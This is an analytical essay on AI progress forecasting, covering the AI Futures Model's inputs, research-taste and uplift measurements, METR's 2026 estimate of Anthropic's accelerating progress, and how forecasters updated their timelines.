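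Changing one of Kokotajlo's medians at a time gives these results from the formula:

| Change | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Doubling time is 6.9 months | 29 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | 25 |

The last row uses the full AI Futures Model's median uplift for the milestone, which the forecasters consider a little too high. Using it instead of 20 adds less than four months to the wait. A growth factor would also matter little because so few doublings remain. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, the wait would fall from 21 months to 19.

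The new model is still sensitive to its inputs, but now to today's uplift and its growth. Values of 1.04 and 4 for today's uplift give dates about 31 months apart, a wide gap but much narrower than the growth factor can produce. Researchers can study today's uplift now, but they can't observe how the time-horizon trend will behave at horizons no AI has reached.

When Kwa published his model, Lifland thought that forecasts based on uplift might have ranges similar to those based on the horizon, or slightly tighter, but not much tighter. After discussing it, he and Kwa agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better basis by the end of 2026. In August, the forecasters still acknowledged that the horizon was easier to measure.

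The revenue version fits an exponential curve to the leading company's annualised revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess what revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder, then calculate when AI will reach the corresponding score. Revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so the curve could change even if AI's abilities didn't. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used a median of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow.

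Kokotajlo's three versions gave nearly the same date, although they share several assumptions. The change did not bring the forecasters' dates closer together. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, their overall medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, so he still thought a very late date was possible.

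### Tests of research taste

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. After studying this result, Kwa wrote that someone needed to run experiments on research taste, and that he and David Rein were thinking about how to do so.

By August 2026 a new organisation, P-Zero Research, had evaluated taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Brendan Halstead reported preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans". P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation or its reasons for choosing the subject. The ranking came before the results, but there is no public evidence that it prompted the work.

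The forecasters used the results. Lifland raised his median for the "taste slope", which describes how quickly AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised the ratio of the best human researchers' taste to the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4. Halstead's first estimates, a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35, drew on the same evidence. Kokotajlo kept his slope at 3, already higher than theirs, and his ratio at 4.

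Together, Lifland's two changes raise m, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, by 16%. A higher m makes it more likely that better taste can sustain acceleration by itself. Before the changes, Kokotajlo's medians implied an m about 51% higher than Lifland's. The difference is now 30%.

A tie with human experts is still weak evidence about takeoff, because takeoff depends on how far taste can rise above the human range. The tie shows AI's current level, but estimating a slope requires measuring several AI models of different ability.

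A forecast helped to motivate *TastyBench*, an early benchmark of research taste. The benchmark cites an argument from *AI 2027* that forecasting AI's ability to select experiments is important, because without that ability research would run into shortages of hardware and time. That argument came from reasoning about bottlenecks, not from a sensitivity ranking. *TastyBench* also notes that many tests already covered engineering and few covered the rest of AI research.

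*TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, by how quickly they gathered citations. AI models saw a description of each paper's approach without its results and chose the more promising project from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. However, the developers didn't test any people, and citations may reflect a research team's fame or computing power as much as the quality of its idea.

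In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test of how well AI judges proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% and human researchers scored 77%. Anthropic used human judgement as the correct answer because such proposals are hard to check any other way. It said it wanted to improve research, since a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time. A forecaster who relied on TASTE instead of P-Zero's evaluation would probably have had less reason to raise the slope.

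### Measuring uplift

METR's work on uplift began before forecasters made it a central input. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

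The developers studied by Becker and colleagues expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker and colleagues wanted to narrow the gap between what benchmarks measure and what AI does in real work. They published in July 2025, five months before the AI Futures Model, so that model's ranking cannot have prompted their study. The three-input model would also have failed with their result, which corresponds to an uplift of about 0.84. In that model, uplift minus one grows exponentially, and exponential growth cannot turn a negative number into a positive one.

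METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2 |
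| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR also thinks the estimates are too low, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

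Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift. The experiment is less useful for setting an upper bound because it probably missed the programmers and tasks that benefit most. METR justified the research by calling programmers' productivity an important input to the acceleration of AI research. That reason concerns forecasting, but it does not depend on where uplift ranks in any model.

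Company surveys reach the right people, but the answers may be unreliable. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and its survey for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suggests asking managers about the value of their employees' work, because people who report their own speed may count quick tasks that were hardly worth doing.

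A sensitivity result did lead Kwa to prefer one measurement over another. Kwa (2026) wanted to calculate how much AI had raised the total output of Anthropic's researchers. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here describes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If coding took a share c of researchers' time before AI and AI now makes them g times as fast at it, their uplift is

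U = (c × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − c)^(1/(σ − 1)),

or g^c when σ = 1. This assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding. With c = 0.5, the estimates are:

| Elasticity, σ | Uplift if code output is 8 times higher | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.5 |

The estimate from code output barely changes with σ because output already reflects how researchers have rearranged their time. If other work holds them back, they spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in output means coding has become much more than eight times as fast. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, and a smaller increase in speed produces the same output. Kwa therefore recommends measuring code output instead of coding speed if a company can measure only one. The estimate is especially stable for an eightfold rise because the effect of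 σ almost disappears when output has risen about 7.4-fold.

His result is much more sensitive to the coding share, c, than to σ, and he fixed c at 0.5 for simplicity. With σ = 1, a coding share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3. Records of how researchers have spent their time might therefore be more useful than a better estimate of σ.

If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same function (a rough figure from METR's first trial), true output has risen only 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, Kwa's more detailed model, which separates important code from less important code, gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

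### Criticism, cost and convenience

Outside criticism may have contributed to the move away from the horizon. This explanation overlaps with the influence of sensitivity results, because titotal's June 2025 critique included a sensitivity test of the starting horizon. The critique did not persuade AI Futures Project to abandon the measure. In January 2026, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quoted the project's recent description of the horizon as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

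Long tasks were also becoming expensive and hard to use. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR had few tasks left that the newest AI models could not do, so its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

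These difficulties do not explain the August change well, because AI Futures Project considered the horizon more measurable than uplift. Randomised trials of uplift are also expensive. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked for about 490 hours at $150 an hour, for a total of about $74,000, which would cover nine 160-hour tasks at Lee's minimum rate. METR also continued to develop harder tasks for measuring horizons. Cost explains the appeal of surveys and company records better than the use of trials.

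Epoch AI's research on algorithmic progress and training compute may be an earlier case of sensitivity results influencing what forecasters study. Epoch AI published a ranking of the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model, and some of its research concerns quantities on that list. But almost any AI forecast needs those quantities, so the overlap is weak evidence that the ranking guided the research. Cotra's biological anchors model is even less likely to have prompted it, because the model treated algorithmic progress as a fixed trend, and a sensitivity analysis of the model's uncertain inputs could not have ranked that trend.

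Convenience seems to have influenced which inputs Kwa proposed to measure. In his February note for METR, he suggested using randomised trials, questions to employees, and transcripts of people working with AI to estimate f, the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Yet f had only a modest effect on the date his model forecast.

A week later, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reported time savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for seven METR staff on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These figures are a soft upper bound on uplift, because people choose to use AI where it helps most. A week is too short to suggest that Kwa's ranking prompted the analysis.

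Repeated measurements of f would also show how quickly automation rises with effective compute. That rate is one of the two most influential inputs in Kwa's model, and his list includes repeated uplift studies and comparisons between older and newer AI models to measure it. The list includes no way to measure the other input, β, which is the rate at which software improvements get harder.

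## How far did forecasts move when a decisive input was measured?

The AI Futures Model calculates the pace of AI progress from other inputs, such as coding uplift and research taste, so METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's pace tested many of those inputs at once. Five days after METR published it, the model's forecasters announced new dates at least a year earlier than their August ones.

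### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

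Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Reading the redacted evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division.

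The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Few forecasters had expected such a large speedup so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

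### How the analysis changes the estimate

METR also varied its analysis choices to test how sensitive the measurement was to them. The results ran from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. Most of the extra width is at the low end, where 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

One such choice is the breakpoint, the date at which the analyst ends the old trend and starts the new one. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives an example from Anthropic's earlier estimates. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8, or 1.86-fold. With the breakpoint at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. The old trend was almost the same in both cases, but the new trend covered a much shorter period in the second, and that period included a jump of about 8 points in two months.

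Slopes over short periods are very sensitive to individual scores. Suppose a slope runs from the breakpoint to the latest score, and that score is 3 points too high. If the two are a year apart, the error adds 3 points a year to the slope, or about 0.2 to the acceleration. If they are two months apart, it adds 18 points a year, or nearly 1.2.

A sudden jump can also look like a steeper trend, and forecasts need to distinguish them because a steeper trend may continue, while a jump need not happen again. Mowshowitz says that, from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with its Mythos models and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, fitted a jump and a change of slope together. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if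 it began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, so a jump explains part of METR's result but leaves a substantial acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

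### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. This illustrative table applies other shares to other estimates of the total:

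| Overall pace | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.9 |

If the estimate for all developers were correct, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

Several critics doubt that AI was the main cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts begun that year, the blogger nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate did not roughly double until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI agents, because agents were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic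 simply benefited later from the same training method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support. On three measures of capability, the best-fitting curve had separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. But other curves also fitted well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

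nostalgebraist's explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than it fits METR's claim about the present. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, and its 80% refers only to the current acceleration. But the public cannot judge how well METR separated the two periods, because Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution.

Another possible cause is more computing power for experiments, which would let researchers test more ideas even without help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a likely cause and points out that METR ruled out only training compute.

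Hiring may have contributed too. dprkay counted two researchers who mentioned it among the 11 METR quoted, and one of the two considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

An informal report from Anthropic's staff, however, gives METR's attribution modest support. Staff said internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks this matches surprisingly well with the tenfold uplift she had estimated it would take to double overall progress. The support is only modest because self-reports have exaggerated uplift before.

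### Filtering the model's runs

The study surprised the forecasters. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had moved their dates only slightly earlier and described the forecasters as "somewhat more confident". Three months later, METR's figures implied an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the August forecasts, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

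To update the model quickly, Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and input distributions and filtered its runs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model many times with inputs drawn from their existing distributions.
2. Record how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026 in each run.
3. Keep the runs that match the new estimate and discard the others.
4. Calculate the forecast from the runs that remain.

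The invented model shows what filtering can and cannot do. Suppose the milestone needs seven doublings and the six combinations below are equally likely. The figures are illustrative:

| First doubling, d | Growth factor, g | Months for three doublings | Months for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.85 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 11.4 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 12.6 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 12.9 | 22.6 |
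| 5 | 0.95 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 15.8 | 40.7 |

If the first three doublings take between 12 and 13 months, only the third and fourth combinations match. One starts quickly and slows down, while the other starts slowly and speeds up, and their dates are ten months apart. Measuring the third doubling on its own can distinguish them, because it takes 4.4 months in the combination that slows down and 3.6 in the one that speeds up. If the first three doublings took only eight months, no run would match, and filtering could not produce a forecast.

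When Lifland and colleagues kept only the AI Futures Model runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May. Together, the two figures imply that the extra speed from AI grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 20% to 70%. Runs that matched only the November figure typically showed faster growth than this, so they also predicted faster progress afterwards.

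The February date depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs from Kokotajlo's distribution would have an acceleration of 1.7 or more. Filtering for 1.7 also treats the estimate as correct, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3.

An alternative is to keep every run and give it a weight according to how well it fits METR's result. In this illustrative example, an acceleration of 1.4 fits half as well as 1.7, and 1.15 fits a tenth as well:

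| Acceleration due to AI | Probability before the study | Weight | Probability after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 70% | 0.1 | 29% |
| 1.4 | 26% | 0.5 | 54% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 1 | 17% |

The most likely acceleration is now 1.4, because the old model still counts as evidence against 1.7. Someone who trusts the model should therefore expect a later date than the filtered runs give. If the study instead exposed a flaw in the model, there is less reason to trust either its old probabilities or the dates from the filtered runs.

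The surviving runs also produce predictions that researchers can check. In the median case, AI's research taste in September 2026 matched a median researcher's. P-Zero's preliminary results suggest that AI had reached at least that level, whereas Anthropic's TASTE test suggests it had not.

### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that do not rely on the full model:

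| Method | Predicted date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives two dates because only one version accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. The second method's date depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If self-reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help at that point, all the uplift appeared within a year, so the trend is steeper and the date is July.

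Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect. But they rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another, and a problem with either source could move several dates together.

After considering all the evidence, every forecaster on the team thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's August median for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, was January 2030, so his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by more than two years. The team said METR's study was the biggest reason for the change.

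They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli, who had at first endorsed METR's findings, objects most strongly to this part of the update. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its results do not show how easily an AI that excels at research could learn everything else. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think this later step will require data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, and METR's result gives them little reason to change their minds.

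In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but perhaps too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and asks whether a forecast should depend so heavily on the exact points on one graph. He also thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published its study, so METR's result added less information for anyone who already believed Anthropic's estimate.

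### Information that a wrong model undervalues

Lifland and colleagues considered whether different input values or changes to the model itself could explain why it had been wrong, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. Wider input ranges might have given the study's result a higher probability if the inputs were wrong, but they might not have helped if a mechanism was wrong or missing.

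In either case, a value-of-information calculation based on the August forecast would have given the study's result little weight. EVSI, the average gain from a study, weights the benefit of each possible result by its probability. If those probabilities come from a flawed model, EVSI can undervalue a study that would expose the flaw.

Suppose the laboratory choosing between two safety programmes has a forecasting model that gives a 4% chance that a study will find rapid acceleration. That finding would raise the chance of early arrival from 40% to 90%, and the laboratory would then gain 80 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 32 by switching to the intensive programme. The study is therefore worth 0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3, so the laboratory should reject it if it costs 3. These figures are illustrative.

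Now suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 25% chance that its model is wrong, and that in this case the study has an even chance of finding rapid acceleration. The probability of that finding becomes

0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 50% = 15.5%.

If the finding would still raise the chance of early arrival to 90%, the study is now worth 5.0, more than its cost. The finding would also raise the chance that the model is wrong from 25% to 81%.

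The study is worth buying if the chance that the model is wrong is above about 12%. A laboratory could abuse this method, since assuming a high enough chance of error can justify almost any study. To limit that risk, it could base the assumed chance on how often past models needed large corrections. AI Futures Project's earlier model contained a programming error and an unnoticed assumption that improvements never get harder, both of which made its dates too early. If METR's estimate is right, the December 2025 model that replaced it gave dates that were too late.
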